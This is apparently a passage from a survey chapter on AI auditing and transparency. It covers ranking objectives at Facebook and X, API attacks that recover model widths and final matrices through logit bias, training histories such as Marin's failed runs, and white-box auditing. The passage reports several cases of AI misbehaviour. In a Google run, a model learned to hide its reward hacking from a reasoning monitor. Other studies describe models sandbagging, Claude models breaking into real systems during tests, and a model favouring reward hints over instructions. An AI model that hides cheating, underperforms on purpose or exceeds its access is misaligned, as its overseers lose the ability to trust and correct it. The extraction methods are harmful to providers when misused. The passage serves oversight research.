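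| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, schedule | What counts as a mistake |
| Objective | How much a default counts against a lost customer | Which weights training will end with |

The inference code can change a decision even if the weights stay the same. Model 1 gave the applicant with a high income and a new job a total of +1. If the bank's code approved only totals above 1.5, the bank would refuse her.

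Settings mostly determine whether training works. Suppose the best value for a weight is 3, and the error is the square of the distance from 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually approaches 3. With a learning rate of 1, it jumps between 0 and 6 forever. The applicant would learn almost nothing about her refusal from the bank's learning rate, but a rival might pay for the information.

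The objective, by contrast, can change whom the network approves. Suppose the bank now has records of ten borrowers with high incomes and new jobs, eight of whom repaid. If a default and a lost customer count equally, approving all ten carries a penalty of 2 and refusing all ten a penalty of 8, so training pushes the network towards approval. If a default counts five times as much, the penalty for approving them rises to 10 while the penalty for refusing them stays at 8, so training pushes it towards refusal. The data, architecture and settings are the same in both cases. The bank changed only the weight given to a default, which reflects somebody's decision about whom to turn away.

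### What an auditor learns

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "skeleton" to mean a system's architecture and how its components fit together. One example in the paper is a hiring system that sorts applicants into job categories, sends each category to a different algorithm, gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommends anyone above a cut-off. An auditor who has the skeleton can see each of these steps and compare them with what the company tells its customers.

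The list of inputs is probably the most useful part. If age is an input, the auditor knows what to test first. If it isn't, the system can still discriminate by age, but only through a correlated input, such as the year a person earned their degree. The system's architecture also shows which component to examine. As Casper and colleagues point out, someone who can only send queries can't study a system's filters separately, so when a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

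For a large language model, the skeleton explains less, because these models take in text and produce text, and nearly every developer uses some version of the transformer. Two models with the same skeleton can also behave very differently, so, as Cen and Alur point out, it is difficult to verify a system's compliance with a particular rule from the skeleton alone.

The pretraining objective is similarly uninformative, since every developer trains its network to predict the next token. Developers differ in what they reward in later stages, and an auditor can learn much more from those rewards about how a developer wants its model to treat people.

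### Facebook's five points

In 2017 Facebook changed the formula that ordered posts in its users' feeds. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported, based on internal documents, that the new formula gave an emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry", five times the weight of a like.

A holiday photo might have a 10% chance of getting a like from a given user and a 1% chance of a reaction. A post about a political scandal might have a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reaction, usually an angry one. If all responses count equally, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.11 to the scandal post's 0.07. If a reaction is worth five points and a like one, the photo scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and the scandal post scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19, so the scandal post ranks first.

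Anyone who saw the formula in 2017 could have done this sum without any data and asked Facebook why it weighted anger more heavily than approval. They would have needed data to work out what sort of post makes people angry. Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect these problems until 2019, and the public heard about them only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

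Cen and Alur think an earlier audit might have led Facebook to justify the weighting or abandon it. This is uncertain, because Facebook kept the weighting even after some employees suspected the flaw. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight as a 'like'* quotes one employee who warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". An outside auditor would probably have contributed more by putting pressure on Facebook than by telling it something new.

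The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the newspaper's emphasis on anger. Users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so most of the extra points went to posts that people loved. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, but a post that drew mainly angry reactions still got five points for each one. Facebook later reduced the value of "angry" to zero.

### What X published

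Facebook's formula became public through a leak. X is the only major social network to have voluntarily published much of its own, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

The first release came in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. Cen and Alur note that outsiders could see from it that about half the posts in a feed came from accounts the user followed. Outsiders could also see that the code boosted accounts that paid for verification. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had already announced the boost, but the code was better evidence of it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, passed on a suggestion that, because of the boost, the Federal Trade Commission might require Twitter to label those accounts' posts as advertising.

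The same release left out the training data, the models' weights and many of their input features, but it included numbers from the ranking formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* concluded from these numbers that negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", counted heavily, which was useful for users to know. The institute also warned that platforms change such numbers often. Twitter had already changed the file containing them once by the time the institute published the analysis.

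On 10 January 2026, Musk promised a new release of X's algorithm source code, with updates every four weeks, and X published it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that this code was "redacted", much like the 2023 version.

X (2026) explains the design in the notes to its release of 15 May. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the whole network for similar material. A transformer called Phoenix then predicts, for each post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, including liking it, replying, reporting it and blocking the author. A formula combines the predictions:

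score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, but the notes did not give the value of any weight. X included a small, trained two-layer version of Phoenix, so people could run the whole process on their own computers, but they had no reason to expect it to produce the same feed they saw on X.

This design has two objectives, and an auditor who asked for only one could easily miss the important one. Phoenix's training presumably rewards accurate predictions, which nobody would object to. The company's preferences are in the weights of the formula, which X can change without retraining anything. Facebook's five-to-one ratio also seems to have been a formula weight. Cen and Alur describe it as part of an objective function, but Merrill and Oremus place it in the ranking algorithm.

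In July Musk went further and promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. This time he also said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

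The next large release, on 13 August, included the working weights and the code that filters posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, found that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that the user will take that action, so the higher weight doesn't necessarily mean that copied links dominate the feed. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.05 and the link 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02. The probabilities depend on Phoenix and the user's own history, so they can't be determined from the code alone.

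Outsiders can therefore compare the value X puts on different actions and see which filters exist, but they can't explain why a particular post reached a particular person. X seems to have recognised that its users want such explanations too. On the day of the August release, it was testing a separate tool to show people whether it had restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*).

The published numbers have kept changing. Peter Mick, who comments on each release after reading it with the help of Anthropic's Claude, tracked them in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread posted after 24 November 2026. He reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, in four steps. He lists weights of 20 for a copied link and 0.708 for a like, a ratio of about 28, down from 40 in August.

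Mick also found code that labels posts written to provoke replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to such a post don't count towards its rank. But the public code doesn't include the final switch that would put this into effect. Mick guesses that it is on, and he may well be right. He can't confirm it even though he has read every release, because whether the published code has any effect depends on a setting on X's own servers.

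X has also made its code less informative by changing how the system works. According to the May notes, X removed every hand-engineered feature and most of its rules of thumb, and now relies on the transformer instead. In 2023 anyone could find the boost for paying accounts in the code, but if Phoenix learned from users' behaviour to favour some group of accounts, the code would not show it. Some hand-written rules remain. Mick describes one that tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to people who don't follow the account.

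Publishing the formula also helps people who want to game it, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute raised in 2023. It probably helps rivals much less. Another social network could quickly copy all of X's weights, but they suit X's users and Phoenix's predictions, which the other network doesn't have.

### Is the procedure the most valuable secret?

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the skeleton and the trained model, and call the procedure "arguably the most valuable intellectual property" of the four. They define the procedure broadly to include the type of model, the objective, how the developer chose the settings, the quality checks, and the criteria for selecting the final model. They argue that the procedure lays out the steps for producing the system, and that access is more dangerous to a company the closer it brings an outsider to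 rebuilding the product from scratch.

A training procedure arguably keeps its value longer than a model's weights, because someone who obtains it can use it for the next model as well, while the weights will be obsolete in a year. The procedure also includes the results of experiments that a rival would otherwise have to pay for.

Company behaviour partly supports the claim. Five of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index release their weights, but only IBM released usable training code. If companies thought the weights were the bigger secret, one would expect more of them to release code than weights. But they may withhold the code simply because it is often written for one company's computing cluster, and preparing it for others to use takes work that brings in no money.

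IBM is also the best evidence against the claim, since it sells its models and still discloses how it makes them. The Olmo team published its whole recipe. A rival that copied it exactly would have to pay for the computing and would end up with a model like Olmo, which is already free. But neither IBM nor the Olmo team has the strongest models, so they have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies with the most valuable procedures don't publish them, and nobody outside can estimate what a leak would cost those companies.

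The claim is also too broad to help much in deciding what to disclose. A rival would most want the settings, which explain the least about how a model treats people. The objective explains the most, and in a feed-ranking or loan model it can be a handful of numbers that give away little of the engineering. Language models are a harder case, because a good way of rewarding answers in reinforcement learning is valuable to a rival for the same reason it interests an auditor.

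### Inferring the architecture from outputs

Companies may find it difficult to keep some architectural facts secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several OpenAI models by sending them ordinary paid queries.

The width is the length of the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In the last step, the model multiplies this list by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

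Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. Call the two internal numbers a and b, and let the logits be a for "cat", b for "dog", a + b for "ran" and 2a − b for "sat". An outsider knows none of this and sees only the logits for four prompts:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ran | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
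| sat | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first, and the fourth is the second minus the first. The column for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two, because all the model's outputs depend on two numbers. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built, which here is 2, the same as the model's width.

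In general, the table of logits is Q = WH, where W is the final matrix, with h columns, and H holds the h internal numbers for each prompt. The rank of Q can't exceed h, and it equals h if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. With a real model, rounding errors make every column of Q look slightly independent. The researchers therefore calculated Q's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the sharpest drop between them. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, repeated this on a toy model of width 64, where the values fell by fourteen orders of magnitude right after the 64th.

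OpenAI gave its customers the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but not the logits. It also let them add a bonus to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues added large bonuses to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then read their probabilities and subtracted the bonus. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they recovered all the logits for a prompt.

Finding the width cost $1 for OpenAI's ada model (1,024), $2 for babbage (2,048), and between $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers also recovered the final matrix of ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 respectively, up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren independently discovered the same leak, which they describe in *Logits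 of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

Google and OpenAI then restricted queries that combined bonuses with probabilities. According to the researchers' companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), this made the method considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bonus, so its models were not vulnerable.

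Providers have since restricted access further, and many now show only the probability of the token the model produced. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, also worked around this limit. They used prompts made of unusual characters, such as Braille and emoji, which make a model spread its probability across many possible next tokens. They ran each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that appeared under nearly all the prompts, and applied the rank method to the resulting smaller table. They also estimated the number of layers from the time a model takes to process long prompts.

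On 32 open models, their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with more than 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about 53%. The researchers ran the models themselves, so the timings had none of the delays that other customers cause on a commercial service. The method typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. A rival would be unlikely to pay this much for a rough estimate of the width. But *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) puts a lower bound on a model's size without using probabilities. It tests how well the model continues well-known texts, since larger models memorise more of them.

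These methods recover very little of the rest of the network. Khilar shows why with a toy layer in which 1,792 of 2,048 weights could change without altering any output. Adding two neurons that cancel each other out also leaves the output unchanged. The learning rate and the objective are even harder to recover, so outsiders can learn what a developer rewarded only from the developer or, as with Facebook, from a whistleblower.

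## Training history: checkpoints, logs and abandoned runs

The training history records what happened during training, including crashes, repairs and abandoned attempts, while the code and settings describe what the developer planned.

| Part | What it is | What it can date or rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights from during the run | Date a behaviour to the gap between two copies |
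| Optimiser state | Running averages of recent gradients | Lets someone continue from a checkpoint and see whether the run goes the same way |
| Loss curves | The prediction error at each step, on training text and on held-out text | Date a breakdown, and help to tell a damaged model from a change in the data |
| Data order | Which documents the network saw at which step | Rules out a document as the cause of anything the model did earlier |
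| Mid-run changes | Settings, code or architecture that someone altered during training | Date the change, so that others can compare the model before and after |
| Evaluation results over time | Test scores for successive checkpoints | Place an improvement in one stage of training |
| Abandoned runs | Trainings that the developer started and dropped | Can rule out a claim that nobody had seen a problem |

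The optimiser state stores the running average of gradients that most training procedures use to adjust each weight. For example, the new average might be 90% of the old average plus 10% of the newest gradient. If the old average is +1 and the newest gradient is −1, the new average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the weight keeps moving in the same direction. Someone who restarts from the same checkpoint without the optimiser state begins with an average of 0, gets −0.1, and moves the weight in the opposite direction. An outsider who wants to repeat part of a run therefore needs both the checkpoint and the optimiser state.

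### Finding when a behaviour appeared

Outsiders could do little research on training history before *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers built it for studying how models change with training and size, and published checkpoints. Pythia is now too weak for some questions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested one of its models on a labelling task, but the model scored no better than chance at any checkpoint, so the test could not show the order in which the model's abilities had developed.

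The same paper got clearer results from Olmo 2, an earlier generation of the Olmo models. It used thirty prompts in which two labels each occurred twice, and thirty in which four labels each occurred once. The smallest model, with a billion weights, repeated a recurring label from the first checkpoint on. When no label recurred, the model should have given none, but it gave one in 63%, 73% and 60% of cases at the first three checkpoints, and in 13%, 3% and 17% at the last three. The difference between 3% and 17% is one prompt versus five and may mean nothing, but a fall from eighteen prompts to four is hard to attribute to chance. The model learned to give no label in these cases between the third checkpoint, at 315 billion tokens, and the fourth, at 839 billion.

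That gap spans about 250,000 training steps. If the developer kept a copy from every 1,000 steps, an auditor could test the middle copy to see which half contains the change, then repeat the process on that half. Eight tests would narrow the gap to 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI, which makes Olmo, saves a copy at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 copies of the model examined in the paper.

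Repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints to find where a behaviour began only works if the behaviour appears once and stays. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found cases where it doesn't. One test gave models examples with swapped labels, so that positive reviews were labelled negative, to see whether they would follow the examples or fall back on what they had memorised. Olmo 3 and Apertus, a Swiss open model, switched back and forth between the two during pretraining. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable, so a developer who logged only those might never notice. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 also generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. How a released model behaves may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training it.

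The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies when patterns of activity linked to character traits form. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, the researchers had a checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens. They took seven of the seventeen they studied from the first 42 billion tokens, where they expected the most change. Apertus has a checkpoint for roughly every 210 billion tokens, so if a trait is already present in the first one, outsiders cannot tell when in those 210 billion tokens it formed.

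Sometimes it is enough to know roughly when in training a model gained an ability. *How2Everything* (2026) tested models on writing instructions for everyday procedures. Olmo 2 with 7 billion weights scored 10.43 at the end of pretraining, 22.29 after the much shorter middle stage and 27.36 after the later training that turned it into an assistant. Anyone trying to explain why the model writes good instructions therefore has reason to check the middle stage's data before searching trillions of tokens of web text. Later training doesn't always raise the score, since in the smallest Olmo 2 model it lowered it slightly, from 6.39 to 5.96.

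Training can also branch. For the middle stage, the developers trained Olmo 2 on the data in several different orders, and for the larger models they merged the results. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows social biases through every stage, had to pick one branch to represent each merged model. Checkpoints are much less useful without a record of which ones led to the final weights.

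An auditor can date a memorised passage in the same way, with the data order as extra evidence. Suppose a model completes a paragraph of a novel word for word when given the opening sentence. The auditor tries the sentence on earlier checkpoints and finds that the one from step 600,000 fails and the one from step 601,000 succeeds. In a run of 1.9 million steps, she then has to search only about one part in 1,900 of the data. If the paragraph is there, she has a likely source, though the model may have memorised it mostly from copies earlier in the data. If it isn't, the model may have learned the passage earlier, lost it and recovered it.

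Dates are even better at ruling out causes. In the false-statement example two sections back, the woman suspected a single news article. If a checkpoint saved before the article entered the training data already produces the statement, the article did not introduce it. This is stronger evidence than an influence score and takes far less computation.

All of this depends on developers publishing their checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tests whether skills emerge in the same order in different models, using nine models from the Olmo, LLM360 and Pythia families. Outsiders can't run the same test on GPT or Claude.

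### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

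Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the numbers in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and "not part of any production model", so the mistake did not happen in the training of Argon itself. Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

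The 61% is a fall in hacking vocabulary, which can be much larger than the fall in the number of hacks that the model admitted. Suppose the model started with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent and 89 admitted. If hacks increased as much as their signs did, there were 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 admitted. Silent hacks would then have quadrupled, while admitted hacks fell by only a tenth. Most of the drop in vocabulary would have come from the model writing less about hacking, not from hacking less, so anyone tracking only the vocabulary would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

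Suppose Google had released only the final weights of this run. An outsider could give the model tasks that are easy to cheat on and would probably find that it cheats, often without mentioning it. She could even estimate the 36.4% figure, but she would have no reason to think it had ever been lower. She might think the model had learned from its pretraining text to keep its reasoning brief, or that it had become good enough to plan a shortcut without writing anything down.

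A checkpoint from the start of the run would show her that the silence grew during reinforcement learning, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The training code, or a log of what the grader saw, would suggest a cause, but she would need another run to test it. Google had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, and studying the final weights could not replace it.

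The mistake also matters for the next model. An outsider who knows only that a model hides its shortcuts might recommend a stronger penalty, which could make the problem worse if it again affects the reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can change a model in other ways nobody intended. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a model that, during capabilities training, came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. Outsiders who wanted to use this method on a commercial model would presumably need records made during its training.

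Developers already treat their models' training histories as evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models might have harmful aims that nobody has detected. Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "somewhat unlikely" based on how the models were trained, and "unlikely" based on tests of the models. The company therefore judges training history to be weaker evidence than testing, but strong enough to include. The public version of the report is redacted, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust.

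### Marin's record of its mistakes

The most candid public history of a large training run comes from Marin, an open lab that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights. One person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The *Marin 32B Retrospective* describes a training run in which the model's prediction error repeatedly jumped and then recovered. Outsiders who followed the run disagreed about whether this mattered, and some told the Marin team that the run was doomed. The team limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates to the model's weights, and also skipped steps that looked unusually large. These measures made the jumps less severe but didn't stop them. Someone also accidentally switched off one of the limits for a few thousand steps,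 which may have made the problem worse.

At step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the jumps became unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimiser state and restarted, and the run was stable for a few thousand steps before the jumps returned. The team then tried Muon, a newer optimisation procedure, which also failed. Finally, it changed the architecture by moving the weights into a network with QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. The error rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never jumped that way again.

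Someone who downloads the final weights finds an ordinary network with QK-Norm and has no reason to suspect that it had a different architecture for roughly the first 40% of its training.

The next stage, a run named Bison, went wrong in two ways. The team gradually lowered the learning rate while adding better data. The resulting model did well on most tests, but it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because some of the test questions had leaked into the training data. The team had already changed its code to remove them, but an old copy of the data was still on the cluster.

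Leaked questions normally raise a score, but here they lowered it because the leaked versions lacked some tags that the standard test puts around each calculation. The model had learned the questions without the tags, so it assigned very low probability to the tagged versions. An outsider with only the score would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic, and would probably not have looked for a leak.

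The other fault was in the shuffling. To mix the data, the team's code sent position x in the training order to document

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of documents, and a and N have no common factor. With ten documents, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, which is a passable shuffle. With a = 9 it is 0, 9, 8, 7 and so on, which is just the original order backwards. If similar documents sit next to each other in the files, the network then gets long stretches of the same kind of text.

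The loss curves showed that near step 190,000 the error on training text shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the error on held-out text did not change. Damage to the model should have affected both, so the team inferred that the training data had changed, although nobody had changed the mix.

The team went back to step 160,000 and reran the stage with a better shuffle and different maths data. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the average over all tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. The team made both changes at once and added Python code partway through, so even this unusually full record doesn't show how much each change helped.

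The project's smaller model also has an untidy training history. The *Marin 8B Retrospective* reports that Marin did not plan the phases of training in advance and made decisions as deadlines and new data came up. When a developer publishes a neat diagram of its training stages, it may have drawn the diagram afterwards rather than planned the stages that way.

### What a list of failures is worth

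Marin's abandoned Bison run used 1.07 trillion tokens. At the speed of the Olmo 3 run, which trained a network of the same size, this would take about 190,000 processor-hours, or $380,000 at $2 an hour. A rival developer who reads the retrospective on the run can check their own shuffle and cached data for the same mistakes in an afternoon. Avoiding those mistakes saves the rival money but doesn't otherwise improve their model.

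Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of this to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed research computing as $1 billion, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption.

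Newer figures come from two Chinese companies that published their spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. For OpenAI, Epoch AI gives a projected total of about $9 billion for 2025, but not the share for final runs.

Denain and Wu point out that if companies spend most of their money finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Companies behind the frontier should then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Without MiniMax's video models, whose cost is very uncertain, its share would drop to about 12% as well, though that figure is probably too low. Three companies are too few to show whether the prediction holds.

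These figures overstate what a list of failures could save, since much of the 90% did not go to failures. A rival would still have to pay to generate synthetic data, for instance. But the saving could be considerable. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, each costs $1 million to test, and two of them work. A rival with no information would spend $10 million to find the two, while a rival with a list of the eight failures would spend $2 million to confirm the others.

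If the developer has already described the two successes in its technical report, the list of failures is less valuable but still useful. A rival trying to improve on the published recipe will probably start with changes the developer already tried, and the list would show which of those failed.

Failures in one setting are also a poor guide to what will happen in another. Marin left out QK-Norm because its 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight trial run had both been stable without it. Marin suspects that Muon needed more tuning, so a rival that read only "Muon failed" could rule out a good method. The useful entries explain why something failed, and they take the developer longest to write.

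Checkpoints can save a rival even more. When Marin changed its model's architecture, it needed about 10 billion more tokens of training to keep most of the benefit of the 2.7 trillion it had already used. A competitor with the same checkpoint could have done the same. Checkpoints from before safety training also help people who want a model that doesn't refuse requests. A log of failures carries neither risk, and neither do most loss curves.

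### Whether anyone can make sense of the logs

Logs only partly explain a training run to people who weren't there. A log of Marin's run would show that a limit on the adjustments was switched off around step 74,000 and back on around step 80,000. An auditor who wants to judge conduct also needs to know that switching it off was an accident, which she knows only because somebody wrote it down. A newcomer would also learn little from names such as "not-quite-so-deep cooldown (Spoonbill)", which is listed in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*.

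The same page also shows how a developer can deal with this with little effort. It links experiments to their measurements and to the discussion that prompted them, and for some it adds a one-line conclusion, such as which tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) worked best. A script generates most of the page and a person tidies it. Experiments without a run or a report don't appear, so the page is not a complete list of what the team considered.

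A written account without the logs has the opposite weakness, because its author chooses what to include. An auditor with both can look up the steps the account describes and ask about any sudden change it leaves out. She would still need a way to check that the logs are genuine.

The size of the logs is a weaker objection than it used to be, because models can do much of the reading. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as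 serious.

Anthropic knew what to look for, as Thiel did when he searched LAION-5B. A search for a subtler problem might have nothing to filter by. An earlier, quicker search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic came across that set while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

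## The trained weights

Few developers publish logs or checkpoints. Outsiders more often get the final weights and little else. The weights and the architecture together determine everything the model computes, but someone who opens the weights file sees only a very long list of numbers.

### Why a complete description is hard to read

Suppose the bank replaces its loan network with one that has two neurons between the inputs and the output. Income is x₁ and job time is x₂, each +1 if high and −1 if low. The network computes

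h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 1 − h₁ − h₂

and the bank approves anyone with a score above zero. The whole network is four weights in the first layer (1, −1, −1 and 1), two in the second (−1 and −1), and a constant of 1.

Most people would have to work through the cases to see what rule these seven numbers produce. For an applicant with a high income and a long time in the job, both neurons are 0 and the score is +1. The same is true for an applicant with a low income and a new job. If an applicant is high on one fact and low on the other, one neuron is 2 and the score is −1. The network therefore approves applicants whose two facts are both good or both bad, and no single weight contains this rule.

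Other weights would produce the same rule. If someone multiplies the first neuron's two incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1, every score stays the same. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the scores either. So an auditor can't tell what a weight does from its size or its place in the file.

Checking four cases is enough to understand this network completely. If the network used thirty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there would be over a billion cases. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Amazon's Ergo is the leading American open-weight model. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses about 55 billion of them for each token. Reading all 1.1 trillion at one per second would take about 35,000 years, and the reader would still have to work out what they do in combination.

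### What an auditor can do with the weights

An auditor with white-box access runs calculations on the weights rather than reading them. The most basic calculation is the gradient of an output with respect to the input, which shows how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. Suppose a loan network takes a thousand facts about an applicant. With black-box access, the auditor would have to change the facts one at a time and send a thousand queries. With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives all thousand sensitivities and takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

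If an applicant's score is +0.5 and the gradient for one of the facts is −2, raising that fact by a little over 0.25 should turn the approval into a refusal. If the fact is trivial, such as the number of blank fields on the form, the auditor has found a fault. Language models are harder to test this way because there is nothing halfway between two words. The auditor can use the gradient to choose which words to swap, but then has to run the model to see if the swap worked.

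Casper and colleagues consider such tests more reliable than black-box ones for finding rare failures, and say that a model that withstands them deserves more confidence. A developer who knows which questions a black-box auditor will ask can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access also lets an auditor train the model further, which can uncover abilities the model has but doesn't use. Suppose the second neuron's outgoing weight in the two-neuron network were 0 instead of −1. The network would still calculate h₂ for every applicant, so it would still pick out people with low incomes who have been in their jobs a long time. But the result would no longer affect the score, so no query could reveal the calculation. A little training on examples in which the bank refused such people would move that weight away from 0, and the network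 would start refusing them again.

Language models can have unused abilities too, for instance because a developer trained them to refuse certain requests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied models that did this, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify them. Further training can reveal what a model already knew, but it can also teach the model something new. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as how many examples a similar model without the suspected ability needs to reach the same score.

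An auditor can also study the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for something in the input. In the small network, h₁ is above zero only for people with high incomes and new jobs, so the neuron is easy to label. Neurons in a language model are rarely that easy to label. One common tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the activity at one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers then try to label each pattern by looking at the text that triggers it, though a plausible label may be wrong.

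Comparing two versions of a model can be easier than understanding either one. If the bank's update changed only the second neuron's outgoing weight, it can have affected only applicants whose h₂ is above zero, so the auditor can ignore everyone else. An update to a language model usually changes many weights, so researchers instead compare the two versions' activity on the same text. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave a language-model agent such comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that could only prompt the model. The advantage may be smaller than this suggests, since a later paper by Kempf and colleagues is titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (2026).

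### How much the tools helped on 56 test models

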